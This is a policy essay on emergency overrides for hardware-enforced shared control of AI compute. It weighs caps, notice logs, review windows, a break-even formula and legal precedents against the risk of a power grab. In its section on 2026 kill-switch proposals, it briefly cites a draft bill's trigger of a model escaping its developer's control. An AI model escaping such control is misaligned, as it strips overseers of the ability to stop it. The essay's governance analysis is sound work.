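Who agrees to an override may matter, as well as how many. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos propose that courts accept far-reaching emergency measures only if they have support across party lines and do not fall hardest on vulnerable groups. Of the three American cases they examined, President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passed this test, while President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt failed. A compute law could require a signature from at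 least one keyholder chosen by the opposition. Chachko and Linos accept that fear can produce a false consensus, which is one reason they also keep time limits. Their test is meant for stable democracies with strong courts, so it relies on some of the protections that a power grab would destroy.

### Caps on compute

A cap on compute limits the damage from a use of the override that nobody stops. It has to cover both the number of chips and the time they run. A limit of 240,000 chip-hours, for instance, would allow 10,000 chips for a day but also 240,000 chips for an hour. The law would also need a yearly limit, or officials could use the full amount every week.

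Even a modest cap on compute allows a great deal of work. If one running copy of an AI model needs eight chips, ten thousand chips can run 1,250 copies, which together do 30,000 hours of work in a day. If each copy works only as fast as a person, that is about 15 years of one employee's time. A cap that leaves enough compute to repair a country's power grid may therefore leave enough to break into its army's networks.

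The cap is hard to enforce because whoever holds a government key can sign any number of licences, and a chip cannot detect how many other chips have received one. Manufacturers could solve this by building the override's public key into only some of the chips, so that the rest would ignore override licences. The chips with the key could also accept a fixed allowance under the override, then refuse any more until they received a licence with five signatures. That would enforce the time limit and prevent repeated invocations without relying on a clock that the chip's owner might turn back.

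### Notice to every keyholder

Instant notice prevents secret use. It would let keyholders object, warn others and begin their review while the chips are still running.

The best technical model comes from web security. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and Google's Chrome browser rejects a publicly issued certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from public logs. Anyone who tricks an issuer into producing a false certificate that Chrome will accept therefore leaves a record that the site's real owner can find. Similarly, chips could refuse an override licence unless it carried receipts from several logs run by different keyholders. The logs could stay private during an attack so the enemy learned nothing from them.

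A receipt proves that a message reached a computer, not that a person read it. Someone planning a power grab might send the notice at three in the morning and then cut the keyholders' phone lines. Requiring more receipts makes secret use harder, but it also makes the override more likely to fail in a real communications outage, when an honest government may need it most.

### Excluded uses

An override should exclude some uses of compute, whatever the emergency. The clearest candidates are domestic surveillance and operations against the legislature, courts, press or keyholders. Large training runs should be excluded too, since they finish too late to help in a fast emergency. Germany's constitution similarly protects political institutions by forbidding anyone to dissolve the lower house of parliament or interfere with the constitutional court's work during a state of defence.

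Surveillance is the hardest exclusion to define, because software that looks for intruders in a phone network may have to examine ordinary customers' traffic. Lawmakers could allow the search but forbid anyone to identify customers or keep their messages, although chips could not enforce that rule.

The data centre could enforce a cruder rule by restricting its network connections. During an override, it might let the chips exchange data only with the power companies named in the declaration. Work on an army network would then require someone to change the filter or carry the results out by hand. A government that controls the building could do either, but it would need the help of people who might refuse.

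### Penalties afterwards

Penalties are most useful against officials who exaggerate an emergency for convenience, because those officials expect to keep working under the same laws. The threat of losing a job or paying a fine might have made the FBI's staff hesitate before sending exigent letters. Imposing a penalty also requires evidence, so the law should require officials to record their reasons before the chips start, and somebody outside the government should keep a copy.

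Someone who intends to seize power has less to fear from criminal penalties, since success would bring control of the prosecutors. A South Korean court could sentence Yoon to life in prison only because his attempt had failed. The threat is weaker still in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and presumptively immune for other official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Penalties might still persuade a data centre manager to refuse a doubtful order, particularly if the law protected managers who asked for confirmation and punished those who ignored an expired licence.

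### Emergency clauses already in force

Several existing rules let officials act first and seek approval later. None concerns access to compute, but they show how lawmakers have combined these limits. The European Union's AI Act allows this for police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square, and for "high-risk" AI systems that have not yet gone through the usual assessment. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows emergency wiretaps, and the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon skip its senior review of certain autonomous weapons.

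| Clause | Trigger | Who decides at first | Deadline for review | If the reviewer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5: live biometric identification | "Duly justified" urgency, for a permitted purpose such as preventing a terrorist attack | Police | Police must ask a court or independent authority within 24 hours | Police must stop at once and delete all data and results |
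| EU AI Act, Article 46: high-risk system without prior authorisation | Urgent and exceptional public security reasons, or an imminent threat to life | Police or civil protection authority | They must ask the regulator "without undue delay", during or after use | They must stop at once and discard the results |
| FISA: emergency wiretap | No time to get a court order, and facts that would justify one | Attorney General, who must tell a judge at the time | Government must apply to the court within seven days | Surveillance ends, and the government can make little use of the results |
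| Directive 3000.09: autonomous weapons | "Urgent military need" | Deputy defence secretary | None | No outside reviewer |

FISA is the best model for notice, because a judge hears about the wiretap when it begins. If the government gets no court order, the surveillance must end within seven days. The government then cannot use what it learned as evidence, and can use information about Americans without their consent only if it points to a threat of death or serious harm. But Congress has lengthened the time limit, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Officials may have good reasons to want more time for paperwork, but similar extensions in a compute law would give a plotter a week to act without a court order.

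The biometric clause in the EU's AI Act gives police 24 hours to request authorisation, but the Act sets no deadline for the decision. Police could therefore keep using the system for days while a court considered the request. An override for compute would need to stop unless keyholders had ratified it, even if a request was pending. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither of its clauses covers the uses that most concern designers of shared control.

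Deleting the results is a sensible remedy when the harm comes from keeping them, as with footage of people's faces, but it would not help if the AI had already entered an army network.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 offers the least protection. Senior officials normally review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review, but not the legal review. Because the reviewers and the deputy all work for the same secretary, the process may be enough to catch engineering mistakes but not to restrain a government.

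### The trigger problem in the 2026 proposals

American politicians and companies spent much of 2026 drafting powers to halt dangerous AI. These powers would be emergency stops rather than overrides, but their drafters also had to decide what counts as an emergency.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, revived a "kill switch" idea that he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations that followed in November would require companies to prepare verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation starting in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra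 Pledges January Action*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, outlined in Congress, would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as one sponsor put it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would apply to any system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The president can dismiss all three, so consultation would add expertise but little independence.

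Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. The article, which advises companies on managing AI risk, adds that a power to shut down a system is of little use if nobody has tested the shutdown.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress comes closest to a measurable trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the leaked text would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found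 such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. A judge would make the final decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

Under Anthropic's draft, an agency that wants to act needs a judge's permission. But the draft's numbers are less exact than they look, because they apply to a forecast. If a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people, the judge still has to decide whether that is a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths.

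Another approach is to test for danger before an emergency. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to set capability thresholds, test their models against them, and commit to the precautions they will take when a model crosses one. This suits an emergency stop, where the danger lies in a model that engineers can examine, but it would not help with an override, where the danger is a storm or an attack somewhere else.

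An override's trigger could instead be harm that has already begun, such as a cyberattack that has cut off power to 500,000 homes. Outsiders can check that much more easily than a prediction. But the government would have to wait for some damage before using the override, or else ask the keyholders for ordinary approval beforehand. A head of state who staged the attack, as in Forethought's scenario, would also meet this condition.

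Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could normalise the use of emergency powers before any emergency occurs. There is a strong case for allowing emergency stops before harm occurs, since waiting until a model had helped someone release a biological weapon would defeat the purpose. But a mistaken start is harder to undo than a mistaken stop, so a forecast that justifies stopping a model should not be enough to justify bypassing the keyholders to start one.

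### What chips can enforce

If engineers built the designs described earlier, chips and licensing facilities could enforce many of these limits, but they could not establish the facts that justify an override.

| Limit | What hardware could enforce | What people must judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate declaration and use | Two signatures from different bodies | Whether the emergency is real and the bodies are independent |
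| Expiry | A fixed allowance that only five keyholders can renew | Whether to renew it |
| Cap on compute | Which chips accept the override, and how much work each may do | How much is too much |
| Notice | Receipts from several logs | Whether keyholders saw the notice and can respond freely |
| Excluded uses | Which approved models may run | Whose network the model is searching, and why |
| Penalties | A record of each invocation that is hard to alter | Who is to blame |

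Even the limits in the middle column depend on who builds and inspects the chips. A government that could secretly order extra chips with the override key would face no cap.

### When review comes too late

The hardest condition concerns time. Let r be the time that keyholders need to learn of an invocation, assemble and decide. Let w be the override window, the time that the chips may run without ratification. Let m be the time a plotter needs to do something with the chips that nobody can reverse. Ratification protects against a power grab, without interrupting honest work, only if

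r ≤ w < m

If the override window w is shorter than the time r that the keyholders need to answer, the chips stop in the middle of a real emergency. If w is longer than the time m that a plotter needs to succeed, the keyholders' refusal may come too late. If m is shorter than r, no window meets both requirements.

Suppose a 24-hour override is used for the attack on the power grid at two in the morning. The electricity regulator confirms the attack, the cyber defence agency signs, and 10,000 chips start searching the grid's software for flaws. All nine keyholders receive a notice, and the chips will stop at two the next morning unless five keyholders ratify the override. If the search takes 60,000 chip-hours, it will finish after six hours, at eight the same morning.

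Suppose instead that the president's allies have staged the attack and the chips are searching the army's command network for flaws. If that search takes as long, it also finishes at eight. The allies use the flaws to take over the network during the morning. In the afternoon the keyholders meet, recognise the deception and refuse to ratify. By then the president controls the army's communications, even though every limit has worked as written.

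A shorter window or a smaller cap would help, but each has a drawback. The next table compares five designs, with times counted from the request. It assumes the search can use any number of chips efficiently and all 10,000 become available once five keyholders agree. The last column shows how much of the same search a plotter could finish if the keyholders never agreed.

| Compute available before ratification | Repair search finishes if keyholders agree after 3 hours | If they agree after 12 hours | Share a plotter could finish |
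| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 hours | 18 hours | 0% |
| 10,000 chips for 24 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 100% |
| 10,000 chips for 4 hours | 6 hours | 14 hours | 67% |
| 2,000 chips for 24 hours | 8.4 hours | 15.6 hours | 80% |
| 2,000 chips for 4 hours | 8.4 hours | 17.2 hours | 13% |

If keyholders can answer within three hours, cutting the override window from 24 hours to four does not hinder the defenders, and it prevents a plotter from finishing the search. The window should therefore be only slightly longer than the keyholders need. Having keyholders on call reduces the need for an override and also makes it safer by allowing a shorter window.

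The cap involves a more direct tradeoff between speed and safety, because every hour the defenders gain comes from chip-hours that nobody has ratified and that a plotter could also use. The safest override in the table lets a plotter finish only 13% of the search, but it saves the defenders less than an hour compared with having no override.

These figures probably overstate how well the limits would work, because defenders must find every flaw that attackers might use, while a plotter may need only one. A lucky plotter could finish after a tenth of the search. The takeover that follows might need few chips or none, so stopping the chips might not stop the plot. But the army would have its own defenders, who could notice the intrusion and disconnect the network.

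Nobody has measured m for a power grab, and it is likely to fall as AI improves. A window that was safe when the legislature approved it could be unsafe a year later. Keyholders should therefore be able to shorten the window by themselves, while lengthening it should take a new law. Once m falls below the time it takes five people to answer their phones, the government's only safe options would be work that keyholders had approved beforehand, or an override whose results could reach only the people repairing the grid.

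## When is an override worth its risk?

An emergency override is worth having if it prevents more harm in real emergencies than it causes by making a power grab more likely. A short formula shows what this depends on, though nobody knows most of the numbers it needs.

### The break-even formula

In an average year, an override does more good than harm if

E × h × L > Δp × G

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
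| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Real emergencies a year in which the government needs compute that nobody approved beforehand | 0.2, or one every five years |
| h | Hours the override saves in each emergency, compared with asking the keyholders | 6 |
| L | Loss for each hour of delay | $2 billion |
| Δp | Increase in the yearly chance of a successful power grab | Unknown |
| G | Loss from a successful power grab | $100 trillion |

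With these values, the override saves 0.2 × 6 × $2 billion, or $2.4 billion a year. Dividing that by $100 trillion gives 0.000024. The override is therefore not worth its risk if it raises the yearly risk of a power grab by more than about 1 in 42,000.

The figure for L is high, which favors the override. The American economy produces roughly $3.5 billion an hour, so losing $2 billion an hour would mean more than half of it had stopped. Multiplying h by L also assumes that losses grow at a constant rate, which is wrong for emergencies in which they jump suddenly or barely grow at first.

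Advance approval removes most of the benefit. If it cuts the hours saved from six to half an hour, the override is worth only $200 million a year, and the limit falls to 1 in 500,000. The limit also depends on how bad a power grab would be:

| Loss from a power grab | Limit if the override saves 6 hours | Limit if it saves half an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 50,000 |
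| $100 trillion | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 5 million |

If someone attempts a power grab once every 20 years, an override that saves six hours fails the test if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.05 percentage points. In a very stable country with one attempt every 1,000 years, the limit is 2.4 points. A government key that made data centre staff much more likely to obey would probably exceed both limits.

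Officials could easily overestimate E by counting how often they use the override. In the earlier example, only one use in eleven was for a genuine emergency, so that count would make emergencies look eleven times as common as they were.

Leaders may also claim emergencies more often once they have emergency powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Jackson, concurring in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, suspected that the framers of the US Constitution had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Germany between the wars, where governments across the political spectrum suspended rights more than 250 times in 13 years.

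### What a government might do without an override

The comparison so far leaves out the risk that a lock without an override won't work. A government that fears being locked out during an attack might seize the compute, build a secret bypass or refuse to join the system. James Madison made a similar point about limits on peacetime armies in *Federalist 41* (1788), writing that it is "in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation".

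This possibility can reverse the result. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful power grab is as follows:

| State of the system | Yearly chance of a power grab |
| --- | --- |
| The lock works and there is no override | 1 in 100,000 |
| The lock works and there is an override | 1 in 10,000 |
| The government has escaped the lock | 1 in 1,000 |

If the government never escapes, the override adds 9 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. That is nearly four times the limit, so the override is not worth its risk.

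Now suppose that the government has a 20% chance of escaping if the law gives it no override, but only a 5% chance if it has one. The average risk is then

without an override: 0.80 × 1/100,000 + 0.20 × 1/1,000 = 20.8 in 100,000

with an override: 0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 14.5 in 100,000

The override now makes a power grab less likely, and would be worth having even if it saved no time at all.

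But if the government is just as likely to escape the system with or without the override, the override raises the risk to 28 in 100,000 and fails again. It passes only if it cuts the chance of escape from 20% to about 14% or less. This threshold takes into account that an override would save no time for a government with a bypass, which already has fast access. The case for an override may therefore depend less on the time it saves than on whether it keeps the government inside the system.

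### Does an escape clause keep governments inside?

The best statistical evidence comes from trade. Governments that join the World Trade Organization promise to limit their tariffs, but they may charge extra "antidumping" duties on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with a domestic procedure for using this exception were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits, and charged lower tariffs. Countries often set up such a procedure because they plan to join, and the study tried to correct for this.

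The same exception also shows the drawback of flexibility. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) reports that governments had used the exception more than 2,000 times since 1970. Trading partners can tolerate a great deal of overuse because an unjustified duty costs money and a government can later remove it, but one misuse of compute might be enough to end the system of shared control.

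American surveillance provides weaker but closer evidence. In the 1990s the government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given it a key to encrypted communications. Conservatives, liberals, technology companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the White House backed down by 1996. Ball, Borger and colleagues report in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that the National Security Agency (NSA) then pursued the same goal in secret. They say it spent more than $250 million a year on a programme that included influencing the design of commercial products, and that it found ways into some encryption chips.

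The Clipper case suggests that refusing a government an open key can lead it to build a hidden one. But the NSA also wanted to read the messages of foreigners who would never have bought a Clipper Chip, so it might have attacked other products even if Clipper had succeeded. If an override gives one government a key, companies and foreign keyholders may also refuse to join, because shared control would no longer protect them.

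After the September 2001 attacks, the American government bypassed a law that already had emergency exceptions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed emergency wiretaps, as well as 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declared war. President George W. Bush instead secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications without court orders. He renewed this permission about every 45 days until early 2007, according to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

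The law's exceptions did not cover what officials wanted to do. One applied only after Congress declared war, which it had not done, and an emergency wiretap still required facts that would justify a court order. The Justice Department lawyer who defended the programme also argued that the Act could not restrict the president's power to conduct national security searches. An override will not keep a government inside the system if its lawyers believe the law cannot bind it.

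Each renewal rested on a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff called these assessments the "scary memos", and no CIA director ever declined to sign one. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, but the Justice Department's inspector general found that the programme had become more a permanent tool than a temporary response. Congress later brought the interceptions under the law by giving the government broader powers than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged.

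The three cases suggest that an override reduces escapes only if it covers the emergencies the government most fears. They do not show how large the reduction is, and the drop from 20% to 5% is still an invented figure.

Some ways of escaping shared control would be easier than others. Seizing a data centre, or using the Defense Production Act to command its owner, would achieve little if the chips still required five signatures. Users might quietly defeat the lock, as the disputed story of the Minuteman zeros suggests. A government that buys its own chips may find it easiest to stay outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres becomes intractable as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks, whereas control over chips already inside the system holds up better. Keeping governments willing to join will therefore matter more as AI becomes more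 efficient.

### Three designs in four emergencies

An average hides large differences between emergencies. Consider three designs, all with keyholders on call and foreseeable work approved in advance:

- With no override, new work always needs five of nine signatures.
- With a narrow override, an independent regulator confirms the emergency and a separate agency signs. The agency can use 10,000 chips for four hours, after which five keyholders must ratify.
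- With a broad executive override, the president signs alone, for any job and any number of chips, until the president decides that the emergency is over.

| Emergency | No override | Narrow override | Broad executive override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile attack | Works if the defence system's licence is current | No faster | No faster |
| Grid cyberattack with communications down | Fails if five keyholders are out of reach | Works if both offices can reach each other and the chips | Works if the president can reach the chips |
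| Epidemic | New projects wait about a day | Saves some hours, but four hours of computing is too little for most projects | Saves up to a day, but tempts ministries to skip review |
| False emergency before an election | A plotter needs five keyholders | A plotter needs two offices and gets four hours | A president who is plotting needs no other signature |

A missile attack gives no reason to choose an override, since any software that could help is already running.

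The grid cyberattack is the best reason to have an override, but a narrow override could be less reliable than the normal rule. Suppose each office has a 50% chance of answering, as in the earlier outage example. An override that needs two particular offices would then work only 25% of the time. The normal rule, which needs any five of the nine keyholders, would work 50% of the time, or 95% if each keyholder had a deputy. To match that 95%, each of the two offices would have to answer more than 97% of the time. Staff on duty day and night with satellite phones might manage this, but the same equipment would help the keyholders too.

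An override licence also has to reach the chips before it works, and in Petrie's design the signer first needs a random number from them. Keeping an override key inside the data centre would avoid this problem, but anyone who seized the building might get the key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

In an epidemic, an override may save more hours but prevent less harm. Suppose one epidemic every 20 years needs large new AI projects, review delays them by a day at a cost of $10 million an hour, and an override avoids the whole delay. The benefit is 0.05 × 24 × $10 million, or $12 million a year, and the limit is about 1 in 8 million. Having keyholders meet daily would be a much safer way to save some of that time.

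Some people feared a false emergency before the 2026 elections. Roll Call's *Top Dems, voting groups gear up for potential midterm ‘emergency’* (2026) describes how Democrats and voting groups prepared in September for President Trump to declare one before the November vote. Morales-Doyle (2026), in *Trump Can’t Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections*, argued that no declaration would let him seize voting machines or send troops to the polls. Both appeared before the vote, so they are evidence that people feared a declaration, not that Trump made one.

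A law can forbid a use of compute, but the president's key would still start the chips. Courts might rule only after the election, too late to undo an attack on voter records or a flood of forged messages. The limits on a narrow override would hold only if the regulator could refuse the president, and even a four-hour override might be long enough for some attacks.

Because this danger is greatest at particular times, a legislature could make the override stricter then. For example, during the 60 days before each national election, it could require the signature of a keyholder chosen by the opposition. In a country that votes every two years, this rule would apply on about 8% of days, so it would affect few real emergencies. However, an enemy who knew the rule could time an attack for those days, and the danger may last past the election, until the winner takes office.

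### The best case for each design

The case for having no override is that a government usually has other lawful ways to act. Jackson pointed out that Congress had already provided three procedures relevant to the steel crisis, including one for seizing a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders, and that Truman had used none of them. Similarly, a government that has prepared can use compute that keyholders have already approved, or call the keyholders at night. Without an override, there is no override key to steal, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether an emergency was real. The case is weakest when communications fail or when the government would respond to having no override by leaving the system.

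Jackson's argument leaves room for a narrow override. He contrasted Germany with France and Britain, where parliament granted emergency powers and could take them back. He concluded that such powers suit a free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Machiavelli describes a similar arrangement in *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*, the chapter of the *Discourses* that defends Rome's dictatorship. He says Venice let a few citizens act in urgent danger without wider consultation, provided they agreed among themselves.

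Economic theory also supports a narrow override, if using it carries a penalty. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and longer lasting, but governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small and break the agreement instead if it is too large. An agency that used the compute override might have to publish its reasons and give up part of its allowance for the next year.

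Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* adds that an override can be useful even if nobody invokes it. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a loss. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way to avoid dismissal. Keyholders who knew that the government could overrule them by accepting a loss might likewise approve urgent requests sooner. Like the penalties discussed earlier, though, such a loss deters mainly overuse.

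Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied a supervisor dealing with someone who is better informed but always wants to do more than is justified. If the facts are easy enough to check, the best rule is to let that person act freely up to a limit and go further only after a check. For compute, this suggests giving agencies a small allowance and verifying larger requests. It doesn't support large-scale use before anyone has checked the emergency, and a secret cyberattack could be hard to check.

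Chief Justice Fred Vinson made the best case for a broad executive override in his dissent in the same U.S. Supreme Court case. He argued that requiring Congress to act first would leave a president "powerless at the very moment" when action was most urgent. Truman's officials had sworn that a strike would quickly cut the production of weapons for troops in Korea. Vinson also recalled that Abraham Lincoln seized the railway and telegraph lines leading to Washington at the start of the Civil War, many months before Congress confirmed his power to do so. Lawmakers cannot foresee every emergency, so a list of permitted uses may leave out one that an emergency requires.

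But Truman acted in public, told Congress that it could reject his decision, and lost in court less than two months later. The government could then return the mills, which it could not do with a captured computer network. One of the precedents Vinson cited, a case about the army's use of private steamers, also held that "the emergency must be shown to exist before the taking can be justified". Under a broad override, the chips could start before anyone outside the president's office had seen proof of an emergency.

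### Objections to the formula

Nobody can estimate Δp accurately enough to apply a limit of 1 in 42,000. Even if a country had an override for 1,000 years without a power grab, that would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 1 in 300. Showing that it was below 1 in 42,000 would take about 125,000 such years, or 2,500 years in each of 50 countries. The formula is more useful for comparing designs. For instance, if two overrides save about the same number of hours, the one that would take more accomplices to abuse is better, even if nobody knows the risk of either.

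The illustrative figures also include a catastrophe caused by an override but not one that an override could prevent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack or epidemic that would cause $100 trillion of damage, and that only an override could prevent it. That adds $100 billion a year to the benefit and raises the limit from 1 in 42,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But a disaster adds to the benefit only if compute not yet approved could stop it and the keyholders would approve that compute too late. Few of the emergencies considered so far meet both conditions.

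Money is also a poor measure of what a power grab would destroy. If a disaster costs $2 billion an hour, a loss of $100 trillion equals about 50,000 hours of it, or nearly six years. Someone who would endure a longer disaster to avoid living under a dictator should value the loss at more than $100 trillion, and someone who expects the dictatorship to fall within months might value it at less. But a dictatorship that used AI to replace disloyal soldiers and officials might never fall, and no sum clearly represents the loss of every later election.

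Adding up losses also doesn't show who suffers them. A power cut may kill hospital patients whatever their politics, while a power grab harms the government's opponents first. A majority that trusts the current president could therefore accept a risk that mostly threatens other people, and could later face that risk itself when a president it opposes controls the override.
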